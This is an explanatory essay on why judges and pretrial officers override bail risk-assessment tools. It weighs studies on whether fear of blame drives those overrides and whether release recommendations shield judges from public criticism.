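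The case remained a political issue throughout 2026. President Trump blamed Brown's freedom on Roy Cooper, a former governor of North Carolina who was running for the U.S. Senate, but Brown had left prison because he had served his sentence. Trump also invoked Willie Horton against Cooper during the campaign. In May the U.S. House of Representatives voted 301 to 116 for a bill that would have the Justice Department publish a list of state and local governments that allow release without money bail. In August Zarutska's family sued the city and a private security company for negligence. Any claim for damages against the magistrate would probably have failed because of immunity.

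The visible drawbacks of stricter bail have mainly been problems with jail space and staff. On the day the law took effect, WFAE (2025), Charlotte's public radio station, reported that several county commissioners worried about the strain on the jail, the sheriff's office and the district attorney. The state paid for ten more prosecutors in the county, and in May 2026 the sheriff announced the reopening of a second jail to relieve overcrowding.

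## Is there evidence that fear of blame drives the overrides?

There is some evidence that fear of blame affects judges' decisions, but it is stronger for defendants the tool rates as high-risk than for those it rates as low-risk. Judges in one city detained more high-risk defendants just before they were up for election, then returned to their usual rate, which is hard to explain unless they were thinking about public opinion. But those extra detentions brought their decisions closer to the tool's recommendations. The evidence is more ambiguous about why judges in Kentucky and Utah so often override the tool when it recommends release. Judges override the tool harshly more often after they learn that someone else's release ended in violence, and some say in interviews that they dread the same thing happening to them. But judges could behave in much the same way without fearing blame.

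### Before an election

Court records don't show whether a judge fears blame, so researchers look for times when a judge has more reason than usual to fear it. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) used the 2017 judicial elections, apparently in the mid-Atlantic city where they had already studied overrides. Their data cover 38,953 cases between November 2016 and July 2019. Of the 55 judges, 17 were up for reelection in 2017.

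For each quarter from a year before the general election to a year after it, the study estimates how the gap in release rates between the two groups had changed. Economists call this method difference-in-differences. A crime wave, a crowded jail or a new prosecution policy should affect both groups of judges, so the gap should stay roughly the same.

Judges up for reelection and the other judges heard very similar cases. In both groups, 43 percent of defendants faced a felony charge and the tool recommended detaining 20 percent. Over the whole period, the two groups also made very similar decisions. Angelova and colleagues report that judges up for reelection released 68 percent of the defendants whom the tool recommended detaining, and the other judges released 67 percent. For defendants whom the tool recommended releasing, the figures were 89 and 88 percent.

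Just before the election, the judges facing voters became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. Shortly afterwards, their decisions returned to normal.

The timing is the best evidence for fear of blame in the research on overrides. A judge who thinks the tool's cut-off is too strict, or who sees something in a defendant that the tool misses, has no reason to change their mind as an election approaches and change it back afterward. A judge too busy campaigning to think hard about each case might rely on the tool more, but would then have followed its release recommendations more closely too, and the effect that Angelova and colleagues report is on detention. The judges were responding to the public, though not necessarily out of fear. Some may believe that an elected judge should decide as the voters would wish, and they hear most from voters during a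 campaign.

However, the effect was a fall in lenient overrides, and we cannot assume that harsh overrides rose too. Fear of blame might not increase them, because an opponent could most easily campaign against a judge who ignored a warning and released someone the tool recommended detaining. Releasing someone with a low score is safer for the judge. So the study supports the general idea that exposure to voters makes judges stricter, but it does not explain why a judge sets bail for a shoplifter whom the tool recommended releasing.

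It also measures only the extra pressure of an election season. The 38 comparison judges presumably had voters or superiors to think about too, and any fear that both groups felt year-round would not show up in the difference between them.

The sample is fairly small and covers only one election. The 17 judges heard 9,513 cases in 33 months, or about 865 a quarter. About 170 of those came with a detention recommendation, which is about ten per judge each quarter.

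Angelova and colleagues also found little change in pretrial misconduct, and they conclude that this kind of public scrutiny does not make judges use the tool more effectively. That may be right, but a benefit would have been hard to detect. Suppose, for illustration, that the judges detained an extra ten percentage points of their high-risk defendants. That would be about 17 people a quarter, or two in every 100 defendants overall. In another study by Angelova and colleagues, about three in ten people released against a detention recommendation missed court or were rearrested. At that rate, detaining them would reduce misconduct by about 0.6 cases per 100 defendants, which is hard to distinguish from normal variation between quarters.

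### After another defendant's violent arrest

Judges can be reminded of what a bad release looks like on any working day, not only around elections. Angelova and colleagues (2023) examined what judges did after hearing the case of a defendant arrested for homicide or another of the most serious violent felonies, such as rape or kidnapping, while on pretrial release. Usually a different judge had released that defendant, so the arrest reflected on a colleague's decision. It also gave the judge hearing the new case almost no information about the next defendants.

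The study follows 60 judges, of whom 51 had at least one such case. It compares release rates in the four shifts before a judge's first such case with those in the four shifts after it, allowing for differences between judges, defendants and times of day. Release rates showed no trend before the case and were on average 5.4 percentage points lower over the four shifts after it. The drop was largest in the second shift, and judges were back to their usual rate by the fourth.

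The fall was concentrated among defendants whom the tool recommended releasing. Judges in the city ordinarily override about 12 percent of release recommendations. Harsh overrides of these low-risk cases rose by 5.2 percentage points, an increase of roughly two-fifths. This is the most direct evidence about what causes harsh overrides.

| Group | Change in release rate, in percentage points | Standard error |
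|---|---|---|
| All cases | −5.4 | 1.7 |
| Non-white defendants | −10.0 | 2.3 |
| White defendants | −0.7 | 2.4 |
| Defendants on probation or parole | −9.4 | 3.8 |
| Other defendants | −3.6 | 1.2 |
| Low-skill judges | −5.6 | 2.2 |
| High-skill judges | +0.2 | 2.2 |

(An estimate smaller than about twice its standard error could easily be due to chance. "Low-skill" judges are those likely to do worse than the tool would at choosing whom to release, for the same number of releases.)

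Almost the entire fall was in the release of non-white defendants. For white defendants, the estimated change is indistinguishable from zero.

Angelova and colleagues interpret all this as an overreaction to a vivid event. People judge something to be more likely when an example comes easily to mind, which psychologists call the availability heuristic. A judge who has just read about a killing by someone on release may briefly see the next defendant as more dangerous than he is, especially if he resembles the judge's picture of a violent offender. If the judges had learned something real about risk, we would expect the change to last and the people they still released to behave better. The change did not last, and the misconduct rate among released defendants fell by only 0.1 percentage points, although with a standard error of 2.5 the study could have missed a moderate improvement.

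Fear of blame would produce the same pattern. In the earlier example of Albright's model, the judge sets bail when the chance of misconduct, multiplied by 10 units of blame, exceeds 0.5. For a defendant with a 4 percent risk, the product is 0.4, so the judge releases him. If hearing about the killing makes the danger feel twice as great, the judge acts as if the risk were 8 percent, and the product rises to 0.8. If the judge's risk estimate stays at 4 percent but the likely headlines feel twice as bad, the blame doubles to 20 units, and the product is also 0.8. The judge sets bail in both cases, so the court record looks the same.

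The details of the results also do little to show whether fear of blame drives the overrides. Memories of a shocking case fade within a few shifts, but the fear of being responsible for one might fade as quickly. The racial gap could come from a stereotype about who is dangerous, or from an expectation that the public would be angrier about a Black defendant's crime than a white defendant's. Jesse Jackson accused the makers of the Horton advertisement of exploiting this difference in public reaction.

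The difference between high-skill and low-skill judges somewhat supports the authors' interpretation, since there's no obvious reason why judges who predict badly should be more afraid of criticism. A chart in *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions*, a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research, shows the low-skill judges' release rate down about 12 points at its lowest. But across all four shifts the two groups differ by 5.8 points, with a standard error of roughly 3, so the difference could be due to chance.

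Research on other decisions shows that recent events can easily influence professionals. Angelova and colleagues cite a study of childbirth in which doctors who had a bad outcome with one delivery method were more likely to use the other for their next patient. Fear of a lawsuit and a vivid memory of the bad outcome might explain this equally well. They also cite evidence that judges and juries react to news coverage of crime and judicial errors when sentencing, and a study of juvenile courts in which severity varied with whether a local football team had won or lost that week. Fear of blame is unlikely to explain the football effect, because nobody would hold a judge responsible for the result of a game. If a football loss can affect a sentence, a killing by someone on release could presumably affect a bail decision even when the judge isn't worried about bad press.

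### What judges say

Between July 2022 and July 2023, the sociologist Sino Esthappan interviewed 27 of the 61 judges then assigned to pretrial hearings in four large urban counties, and watched 50 hours of bond court in one of the counties, for *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments*. The interviews averaged 52 minutes. The article uses pseudonyms for the judges.

Several judges described something very like the blame asymmetry. "Judge Jones" spoke of the nightmare of releasing someone who then hurts a person, and said of such cases in the news that it "could have been any of us". The event study looked at almost exactly this situation, where a colleague's release had gone wrong. Judges in the southern county had a rule, named after the local newspaper, to avoid any decision today that could put them in the paper tomorrow.

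The judges used the scores selectively. Most of the hearings Esthappan watched began with the judge announcing that a statistically validated risk assessment guided the day's decisions. Judges cited a score when it was politically helpful. Otherwise, they said "despite" the score and gave a brief reason for departing from it. Esthappan concludes that judges run a political risk if they release someone against the score and he is rearrested, but face no political risk for being harsher than the score suggests.

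Some of the interviews complicate that conclusion. "Judge Anderson" described people shouting on a judge's front lawn and calling the judge a racist on social media, and said litigants and lawyers had begun making the same accusation. Being too harsh could prompt that accusation, so criticism does not come only from people who want more detention. Worry about public opinion also did not simply depend on elections. Judges stood for reelection in the southern and western counties, but doubts about the political legitimacy of the scores seemed greater in the northwestern and midwestern ones, where bail reform had become a political fight.

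Judges also gave reasons for overrides that had nothing to do with blame. "Judge Garcia" recalled making a lenient override for a 62-year-old caught with a tenth of a gram of crack cocaine, whose high score reflected a long criminal history. In a later hearing, Esthappan watched the same judge interrupt a public defender who was citing a client's low score, and order the client detained because he had allegedly carried a gun with an extended magazine. Garcia had complained in private months earlier that the scores don't account for weapons, and had called such guns killing machines. A sincere belief that the man was dangerous is therefore at least as likely an explanation for the detention as fear of bad press.

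These interviews are good evidence that judges feel more exposed when they release someone than when they detain someone, but weaker evidence that this changes what judges do. People are often poor at explaining their own decisions. A judge might rather blame press coverage for a harsh decision than admit disliking the defendant, or might cite public safety to hide a fear of voters. Esthappan acknowledges that the study does not measure the effect on who goes free.

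### Officers out of public view

Pretrial officers make judgments similar to those judges make, but few voters know that these officers exist. If fear of public blame drives harsh overrides, officers should lean toward detention less than judges do, or not at all.

Overrides lean heavily toward detention. When officers in the mid-Atlantic city disagreed with the tool, which they could do only with a supervisor's approval, they nearly always wanted detention. This is partly because the tool there recommends release for most defendants, so even an officer who disagreed with it at random would mostly be asking for detention. Virginia's trial is stronger evidence, because its grid favoured release for only a little over half of defendants, yet officers overrode it toward detention 23 times as often as toward release.

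Riley's *Overriding (In)justice* (2024) helps to explain why. Riley interviewed 74 people and visited eight jurisdictions. The first 26 interviewees were supervisors and data analysts in pretrial services across 11 states. The other 48 were in Virginia. Most of them were pretrial officers or supervisors, and 16 were public defenders.

Some officers feared blame a good deal, even though the public never sees them. One said that in rape cases they recommend against release whatever the tool advises, because "I don't want it to come back on me", and that they would rather "let the judge override me". Another would not recommend bond for people accused of sex offences against children because of the "optics of the charge", even though these defendants often have no criminal record and so tend to score as low risk. At one agency, prosecutors had confronted officers over the tool's recommendations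 so often that the agency began to print a disclaimer on every report that a computer had generated the recommendation and that it did not reflect anyone's opinion.

So blame can come from a prosecutor in the same courthouse as well as from voters. Officials can also shift it to one another. The officer recommends detention so that any release will be the judge's responsibility. To release the defendant, the judge then has to reject a professional's advice as well as take the usual risk. A judge who follows the recommendation may not fear blame, but the decision still reflects the officer's fear. This could explain some of the harsh overrides in the mid-Atlantic city, where an officer supported about three in ten of them.

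Other officers had different motives. One recommended detention for homeless people who used heroin every day because the officer believed they would die if released. The tool does not count harm to oneself. Another was uneasy about a person with no record who was charged with arson, because there was so little information, and recommended release with a detailed plan. A third admitted to changing the answers about employment and drug use in borderline cases to see whether the recommendation would change, and sometimes keeping the more favourable result. Under Virginia's guidelines, officers should not override more than 15 percent of recommendations, but an officer who has reached the limit can still describe concerns to the judge in writing.

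The evidence from officers counts against the simplest version of the theory, in which elected judges detain people because they fear voters. Officers don't face voters, but they also lean toward detention. This is consistent with a broader version, in which officials fear anyone in a position to criticise them, and Riley's interviews support that version for the most serious charges. But the broader version is much harder to refute, because almost everyone in a courthouse has a boss, a colleague or a prosecutor to worry about, so it fits almost any lean toward detention.

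### Other explanations

A better test is to look at situations where fear of blame and the main alternative explanations predict different behavior. If fear of blame drives the overrides, judges should become stricter when more people are watching or when the penalty for a bad release goes up.

| Explanation for overrides | What it predicts that fear of blame does not |
|---|---|
| The judge disagrees with the cut-off | The judge still ranks defendants as the tool does, and overrides only those between the two cut-offs |
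| The judge has information that the tool lacks | Overrides make decisions more accurate |
| The judge relies on intuition | Overrides become rarer when the judge has time and a reason to reflect |
| The judge has punitive views | Strictness follows the judge's background and beliefs, and stays the same when nobody is watching |
| Prosecutors or police press for detention | Overrides follow their requests, and become rarer when they are absent |

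Disagreement about the cut-off is the hardest explanation to separate from fear of blame, because fear is one reason to want a different cut-off. In Albright's model, the frightened judge differs only in setting bail at 5 percent risk instead of 50. Such disagreement clearly matters in Kentucky, where the legislature recommended release for far more people than judges had been releasing.

Fear of blame cannot be the whole explanation, though. Albright finds that a recommendation to release made Kentucky judges more lenient in borderline cases, but a judge who already knew a defendant's risk level and had a firm cut-off in mind should have ignored the legislature's cut-off. In the mid-Atlantic city, Angelova and colleagues checked whether judges agreed with the tool's ranking of defendants. A judge who wanted to release fewer people but trusted the ranking would detain those with the highest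 scores, and the people released would then misbehave exactly as often as if the tool had chosen the same number. For most judges, the people released misbehaved more often, which means these judges disagreed with the tool about which defendants to release as well as how many.

Fear of blame might explain that too if some crimes bring far more blame than others. A judge who worried only about violence might knowingly release people who were likely to miss court and detain anyone who seemed capable of an assault. That judge would do badly on a measure that counts every kind of misconduct but should do well on one that counts only violent arrests. When Angelova and colleagues counted only violent arrests, most judges still did worse than the tool, so if they were trying to avoid the crimes that make headlines, they did it poorly.

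Judges have information that the tool lacks. In *Man and Machine*, a review of research on judges and risk tools, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) divide this information into case details that help predict what a defendant will do, such as a gang tattoo, and noise, such as the defendant's demeanour or the judge's own tiredness. They add that a judge may also have aims other than prediction, such as retribution. A judge who acts on the predictive details should improve on the tool.

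The low-skill judges in the mid-Atlantic city mostly seem to have been acting on noise. They were much less likely than the high-skill judges to release people who had no telephone number or an out-of-state address, though neither is a good predictor of misconduct. They were also more likely to release people accused of violence against an adult, though that accusation does predict misconduct. This last pattern is very hard to explain by fear of blame, because a judge afraid of bad press should be especially wary of defendants accused of violence, and these same judges became stricter after someone else's violent arrest. Mistaken beliefs about risk explain their behaviour better.

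In New York City, the UChicago Crime Lab (2024), a University of Chicago research centre, has applied a method that can help distinguish judges' mistakes from their motives. The method starts from the assumption that a judge accurately predicts who will miss court, using the recorded facts and whatever else the judge can see, and then decides according to the judge's own preferences. If the judge's decisions do not fit that assumption, the judge must be misjudging the risk. A judge who predicted well but feared blame would fit it, because fear counts as a preference. A judge with sincerely strict views would fit it too, so the method can distinguish fear from error but not from strictness.

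The case for intuition starts from the speed of the hearings. For *The Intuitive-Override Model*, DeMichele, Comfort and colleagues interviewed judges in three places that use the Public Safety Assessment. They interpret the interviews using a theory from experiments with trial judges, which is that judges, like everyone else, decide quickly by intuition and sometimes correct themselves by careful thought. (In the title, "override" means careful thought prevailing over intuition, which is nearly the opposite of its meaning here.) The researchers suggest that a risk score could prompt that careful thought, but they do not test the theory.

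In one of Esthappan's interviews, "Judge Brown" found the score most useful when there was no time to read the file. With more time, the judge would look for the reasons behind a high score to decide whether to agree with it. If other judges do the same, they follow the tool when rushed and have the opportunity to override it when they can reflect. This suggests the opposite of another plausible account, in which a judge with two minutes and an alarming police report reacts to the report. Relying on intuition also gives judges no particular reason to lean toward detention, unless their intuitions already lean that way.

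DeMichele and colleagues also found that judges used a defendant's criminal record and past violence to assess how blameworthy he was, which is a question for sentencing. In the mid-Atlantic city, the law lets bail judges consider only the risk of misconduct. A judge who thinks a defendant deserves a few nights in jail would override a release recommendation even if nobody would ever hear about the decision.

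Judges' careers offer some evidence for punitive views of this kind. Inquest's *When the Judge Used to Wear Blue* reports that New York City judges with backgrounds in law enforcement are more likely to order detention and set high bail. They work under the same state law and see the same press coverage as their colleagues, so the difference probably comes from what they believe or how they learned to see defendants. Punitive views would also explain why officers lean toward detention even when the public doesn't see their decisions, and why Virginia's judges differ so much from one another although they all depend on the same legislature for reappointment. They would not explain why judges become stricter before an election and more lenient afterwards.

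The two explanations can also work together. If a mayor or governor tries to avoid blame by appointing former prosecutors and police officers, those judges may be strict out of conviction. Fear of blame would then have affected who became a judge but not how any one judge decides, and researchers who looked for fear among the judges would find none.

Pressure from prosecutors and police is easier to assess, because in some places it is largely absent when the judge decides. In the mid-Atlantic city, the prosecutor almost never attends the bail hearing, and Kentucky's judges decided by phone before a prosecutor was involved. Judges in both places still made many harsh overrides, so these overrides can happen without a prosecutor in the room. Police still influence the decision, since their account of the incident is often most of what the judge knows.

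Where prosecutors take part, they seem to influence bail decisions. Their policies may explain some of the differences between New York's boroughs. In Philadelphia, the district attorney's office stopped asking for cash bail in categories that made up nearly two-thirds of all cases. Bail magistrates could still set money bail in those cases, but the way they set it changed. They may have been deferring to prosecutors already, or releasing someone may have become less risky for them once they could point out that the prosecutor had not asked for bail.

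## Does a recommendation to release protect the judge from blame?

A recommendation to release makes judges more lenient, but nobody has shown that it does so by protecting them from blame. In Kentucky, judges became noticeably more willing to release people without money bail once the law recommended it, even though most had already been using the same risk levels. Albright's explanation is that judges expect less blame for a release that goes wrong if it followed a recommendation. The most direct experiments on public opinion do not support this explanation. People who read about a judge whose lenient decision ended in a death blamed the judge at least as much when a tool had recommended that decision.

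### Two predictions

Courts usually introduce a risk score and a recommendation together, which makes it hard to tell which one changed judges' decisions. Kentucky introduced them separately. Pretrial officers calculated risk levels the same way just before and after House Bill 463 took effect in June 2011, and the law added a recommendation only for low- and moderate-risk defendants.

Albright uses this to compare two theories. If a recommendation only informs the judge about risk, the new one should have changed nothing, because it conveyed only that the defendant was low or moderate risk, which the officer could already tell the judge. If a recommendation makes a bad outcome less damaging to the judge, judges should have released more low- and moderate-risk defendants without money bail and treated high-risk defendants as before.

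In the earlier example of Albright's model, setting bail carries 0.5 units of expected blame and misconduct after a release brings 10, so the judge sets bail whenever the risk is above 5 percent. If a recommendation to release cuts the blame for misconduct from 10 units to 4, releasing someone with a 12.5 percent risk carries an expected blame of 0.125 × 4 = 0.5 units, the same as setting bail. The threshold therefore rises from 5 to 12.5 percent, and the judge now releases defendants whose risk is between those figures, even though the judge's estimates of their risk haven't changed.

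A recommendation to release could also reduce the judge's fear of a rare catastrophe. A one-in-a-thousand chance of a crime that brings 1,000 units of blame adds one unit of expected blame. If the recommendation reduced that by the same 60 percent, the remaining 0.4 would be less than the 0.5 for setting bail, so the judge would release a defendant who posed no other risk. This works only if the public accepts the recommendation as an excuse after a murder as readily as after a missed hearing.

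### Before and after June 2011

Albright's first method, difference-in-differences, uses high-risk defendants as the comparison group, because they received no recommendation before or after the law. If judges had become more lenient overall that summer, release without money bail should have risen for both groups.

Release without money bail became more common only for low- and moderate-risk defendants. Before the law, 31 percent of them got it. That share rose by about 15 percentage points, or about half, relative to the high-risk group. (The text gives about 131,000 cases and 15 points, while the detailed results give 142,466 cases and 16 points.) At scores of 14 and above, the rates before and after the law were nearly identical.

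Albright had less than three months of decisions from before the law, because the scoring formula changed in March. The two groups moved in parallel during those months, but that is not much time to notice a difference in trends.

The recommendation may not account for the whole increase. The law also required judges to consider the risk level, which had been optional, so some judges may have started hearing the risk level at the same time as the recommendation.

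### Thirteen points or fourteen

The second method compares defendants on either side of the cut-off. The tool recommended release for defendants with 13 points but not for those with 14, though their predicted risks were almost the same. After the law, being just below the cut-off raised the chance of release without money bail by 12.7 percentage points.

Some of that gap existed before the law, when defendants just below the line were 6.5 percentage points more likely to be released without money bail. Even then, the officer described a score of 13 as "moderate" and 14 as "high", and people just above the line were more likely to have an earlier felony conviction. Albright subtracts the old gap from the new one and attributes the remaining 6.2 percentage points to the recommendation. Judges had been granting release without money bail to 16 percent of defendants who scored 14, so this is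 an increase of about 40 percent.

Albright then adjusts for the roughly 20 percent of cases in which judges had not been using the risk levels before the law. That estimate comes from the cut-off between low and moderate risk, where the gap was 7.9 points before the law and 9.9 after it. If that estimate is right, the old 6.5-point gap at the higher cut-off included only 80 percent of the label's full effect. The full effect would then be at most 8.1 points (6.5 ÷ 0.8), so the old gap left out at most 1.6 points. The recommendation's own effect was therefore between 4.6 points (6.2 − 1.6) and 6.2 points, an increase of roughly 30 to 40 percent.

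The real uncertainty is wider than that range, which is calculated as if the 80 percent figure were exact, although the two-point difference behind it was not statistically significant. For people with a score of 13, the first method gives 10.1 points and the second gives 6.2 before the adjustment. Albright's headline figure has also changed, from 50 percent in the March 2024 version to 40 percent in a later abstract and 30 to 40 percent in 2025. The recommendation clearly made judges more lenient near the cut-off, but the size of the effect depends on the method.

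Albright's last check uses the misdemeanor defendants with a score of zero. They make up 7 percent of cases, and a judge could recognise them as low risk without hearing the label.

| Defendants | Released without money bail before the law | Increase, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| All low and moderate risk | 31% | about 15 |
| Near the cut-off of 14 | 16% | 6.2, or 4.6 to 6.2 after adjustment |
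| Misdemeanor charge and a score of zero | 66% | about 15 |

The bottom row is the best evidence against the theory that recommendations influence judges only by informing them. Recommendations could have informed judges about some defendants, because the risk levels ranked defendants without giving odds. A judge who had thought "moderate" meant a one-in-three chance of misconduct might have concluded from the new law that the danger was smaller. It is much harder to see what a judge could have learned about a first-time misdemeanor defendant with no risk factors.

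### Other reasons to follow a recommendation

Albright's data include judges' decisions but not how much blame they expected or received. Ruling out the first theory would not be enough to establish the second, because several other motives would also have raised leniency.

Some judges presumably followed the statute simply because it was the law. Others may have accepted the new default out of habit, or to avoid having to give a reason for departing from it. A recommendation to release could also increase the blame for a needless detention, because a defence lawyer can ask why the judge jailed someone whom the legislature wanted released.

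In the example, each of these can produce exactly the same decisions as cover:

| What changes | Size of the change | New threshold for setting bail |
|---|---|---|
| Less blame for misconduct after a release | From 10 units to 4 | 12.5% |
| More blame for a detention | From 1 unit to 2.5 | 12.5% |
| Effort, or discomfort at departing from the law | 0.75 units whenever the judge sets bail | 12.5% |

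These three judges could not be told apart from records of their bail decisions. Effort alone seems a weak explanation, since it takes a second to say "flight risk" to the officer. Obedience is more plausible, but it cannot have been a strong motive for the median judge, who overrode the default in nearly two-thirds of cases.

Albright cites older evidence that a recommended outcome influences judges even when it is wrong. Bushway, Owens and Piehl studied cases in which someone had miscalculated the range under the sentencing guidelines, and found that sentences shifted in the direction of the mistake. Judges who treated the recommended range as a starting point would be swayed by such mistakes whether or not they feared criticism.

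The pattern across scores is also ambiguous. Release without money bail rose by 10 to 20 percentage points at every score from 0 to 13, which Albright counts as evidence that a recommendation protects judges from blame. But the judge in the example changes decisions only for defendants whose risk is between 5 and 12.5 percent, so we might expect a larger increase at some scores than at others. A fairly even increase could come from judges with very different thresholds, or from judges who decided to follow the new law more often whatever the score.

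The law's effect later faded, but that doesn't settle the matter either. Judges could still cite the statute if a release went badly, so it seems more likely that they became less inclined to obey the law than that they lost protection from blame. But that protection could also have weakened if voters forgot the law or judges saw a colleague blamed despite it.

In the 2024 version, Albright also used political protection to explain why judges who saw more Black defendants responded less to the recommendation. These judges may have thought the recommendation protected them less in racially mixed places, where the public might scrutinise lenient reforms more closely. Albright compared this with Feigenberg and Miller's research on the American South, which found the harshest punishment where about 40 percent of defendants were Black. The explanation is possible, but Albright did not measure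 how much protection judges thought they had.

Albright's wording has become more cautious about the mechanism. In the 2024 abstract, Albright attributes the effect to "reputational cover", and in the April 2025 abstract to a reduction in judges' "liability", which must mean political exposure, since judges are generally immune from lawsuits. The abstract on the Minneapolis Fed's website in 2026 has neither term and instead describes recommendations as "changing the cost of certain decisions". That broader wording fits the evidence better, because judges may follow recommendations out of obedience or to save effort, as well as to avoid blame. Even in January 2025, when McKay interviewed Albright, the claim was only that some of the blame "may go to the legislature".

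Judges sometimes try to shift responsibility this way. Albright cites a 2022 report in The Appeal, a criminal justice news outlet, that New York City judges routinely said in court that they were releasing people only because the law forced them to. Virginia's risk scores for sex offenders may have given judges a similar excuse. These examples suggest that judges want protection from blame, but they don't show that judges get it. The New York judges were also citing a legal requirement, which is a better excuse than advice they were free to reject.

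### When release recommendations disappeared

If a recommendation to release makes officials more lenient, taking it away should make them stricter. On June 5, 2017, Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the US agency that detains people facing deportation, stopped its risk tool from recommending release for anyone. The tool had previously been able to recommend detention or release, or refer the case to a supervisor. According to Defense One (2018), the Department of Homeland Security said it made the change to align the agency's processes with an executive order on immigration enforcement.

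Hausman (2025) found in *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions* that releases fell by about half after the tool changed, from around 10 percent of decisions to around 5 percent. Hausman looked for a sudden break at the date of the change, so a gradual tightening of policy or a slow shift in who was arrested would not easily explain the result. After the change, the tool recommended detention in more than nine cases out of ten, and officers overrode those recommendations only slightly more often than before.

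This fits Albright's finding, but it does not isolate the effect of the recommendation, because ICE changed how the tool scored flight risk at the same time and Hausman could not separate the two effects. The agency also cut referrals to supervisors by two-thirds, which removed another possible route to release.

The officers' position makes it even harder to tell whether protection from blame affected their decisions. They answer to supervisors, and the agency's leaders had just shown, by changing the software, that they wanted more detention. Supervisors also became more likely to overrule an officer who ordered a release against the tool's advice. Officers might therefore have stopped ordering these releases because it seemed pointless or because employees are supposed to follow agency policy, even if they had no fear of what would happen if a released person committed a crime.

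Even before the change, officers overrode well over half of the recommendations to release and almost none of the recommendations to detain. If a release recommendation gave these officers any protection from blame, it was usually too little to persuade them. Hausman knew of no other setting in which officials so rarely rejected recommendations to detain, and suggested that this may reflect the officers' lack of independence.

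The tool had already stopped recommending release on bond under an Obama-era policy, according to an article on the *disappearance of discretionary detention*. Together with the 2017 change, this left detention without bond as the only substantive recommendation the tool could make.

### Whom does the public blame?

*The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers* (Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy, 2024) reports experiments that directly tested whether advice protects a judge from blame. All participants read about a judge who gave probation to a repeat drunk driver, who then drove drunk again and killed a pedestrian. In some versions the judge decided alone. In others, a computer algorithm, a probation officer or both had recommended either probation or prison. Participants then rated how much they blamed the judge, on a scale from 1 to 10.

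The first study used two samples of American adults, about 2,800 people in all. Participants blamed the judge slightly more when the algorithm had recommended probation than when the judge had decided alone, although they should have blamed the judge less if a recommendation protects against blame. The increase was about 9 percent of the scale, compared with about 6 percent when the judge had rejected a recommendation of prison. The researchers found no significant difference between advice from an algorithm and advice from a probation officer, and the advice did not affect whether participants said they would vote for the judge.

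People blamed the algorithm when it had recommended probation, but they didn't blame the judge any less. Participants seem to have blamed both, rather than shifting blame from the judge to the algorithm as the idea of cover assumes. *Blaming Humans and Machines* (2023) cites another experiment, in which people blamed AI and human decision-makers about equally over bail decisions. That result supports the idea that people will blame a machine, but it doesn't show that they will blame a judge less for following its recommendation.

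A second study, with 1,423 people, found no significant increase or decrease in blame from the algorithm's advice. The small increases in the first study may therefore have been chance or too slight to matter, but neither study found that the advice reduced blame, as it would have to do to protect the judge. In the cost example, this protection reduced blame by 60 percent.

In the second study, Ozer and colleagues also looked at why following the algorithm's advice might not protect a judge from blame. They found some evidence that people saw a judge who agreed with the algorithm as giving up the duty to decide, and blamed the judge for that. One participant pointed out that judges "hold the office". The researchers warn that this part of the analysis is fragile, but it suggests that judges may struggle to avoid blame by pointing to a score.

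The experiments differ from Kentucky in ways that could matter. They concerned probation for someone already convicted, and the advice came from an algorithm designed by experts, not from a law passed by elected legislators. Following a law may protect a judge from blame better than following an algorithm does. The participants also read only one short story, without hearing the judge's explanation or an opponent's attack advertisement. None of them read about a judge who had jailed a harmless person, so the experiments do not measure whether judges are blamed more for releasing than for detaining.

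Albright's theory could also be right about judges even if a recommendation to release doesn't reduce public blame, since judges act on what they expect. Kentucky's judges may have believed in 2011 that the new law would protect them. The experiments cast doubt on that belief, and if it was mistaken, judges might have abandoned it the first time one of them was blamed for a release the tool had recommended.

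Surveys about acceptable risk suggest a more tolerant public. Palo Alto University's *Bail reform* summarises work by Scurich and Krauss (2020), who asked 420 Californians how likely a defendant would have to be to miss court or commit a new crime before a judge should refuse release. The typical respondent would release at a risk of up to 33 percent and detain at 60 percent or more. Even the lower figure is far above the thresholds of 5 and 12.5 percent in the example, so a judge who applied the respondents' stated thresholds would release many more people. But the researchers asked in general terms, without examples of what might happen, and someone who accepts a one-in-three risk in a survey may still be furious at a judge after a particular killing.

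In Charlotte, Magistrate Teresa Stokes followed the county's risk formula but still faced calls for her removal after the killing of Iryna Zarutska. We cannot know whether the reaction would have been worse without the recommendation.

After Christian Rodgers was shot dead in New Jersey in 2017, his mother sued the foundation behind the Public Safety Assessment, alleging that the killer had been free because of the tool. She sued under the state's product liability law, which covers defective goods. In *Rodgers v. Christie* (2020), a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of her claim because the tool was not a "product" under that law. The decision did not make the judge liable instead. Political blame is a separate matter, and voters can direct it only at people who hold office.

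### When the tool recommends detention

A recommendation to detain may instead expose a judge to more blame for releasing someone, because it leaves a written warning on the record that critics can quote if the defendant commits a crime. The legal scholar Harry Surden, whom Ozer and colleagues quote, argues that this makes it safer for a judge to adopt the tool's recommendation. Albright's 2024 version describes the extra blame as a consequence of "going rogue".

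Suppose a recommendation to detain raises the blame for misconduct in the example from 10 units to 25. The threshold for setting bail then falls from a 5 percent risk to 2 percent. Take two defendants who each have an 8 percent risk but receive different recommendations, perhaps because one county's cut-off is stricter than another's. With a recommendation to release, the blame for misconduct is 4 units, so the expected blame for releasing the defendant is 0.08 × 4, or 0.32, which is less than the 0.5 for setting bail. With a recommendation to detain, it is 0.08 × 25, or 2, which is more than 0.5. The same judge would release the first defendant and set bail for the second, despite their equal risk.

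The best-known real case is that of Darrell Brooks, who drove an SUV through a Christmas parade in Waukesha, Wisconsin, in November 2021 and killed six people. He had recently left jail in neighbouring Milwaukee County on $1,000 bail, after being accused of running over a woman with his car. This case led to the calls to remove Milwaukee's district attorney. Albright notes that critics objected partly because the bail did not match Brooks's risk assessment. A court commissioner had set the bail, although Albright says the district attorney did. Prosecutors in Wisconsin only recommend an amount.

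Critics could point to the risk assessment as a specific warning that officials had failed to heed. But six deaths at a Christmas parade would have caused an outcry over a $1,000 bail even without a score, so the case cannot show how much blame the assessment added. Much of the anger also fell on the elected prosecutor rather than on the official who had made the decision.

Other professionals describe the same worry. Albright quotes a school therapist whom The New Yorker interviewed about software that flags students at risk of suicide. The therapist found it hard to imagine letting a student go after the software had rated the student high risk. A therapist, unlike a judge, can also face a malpractice claim.

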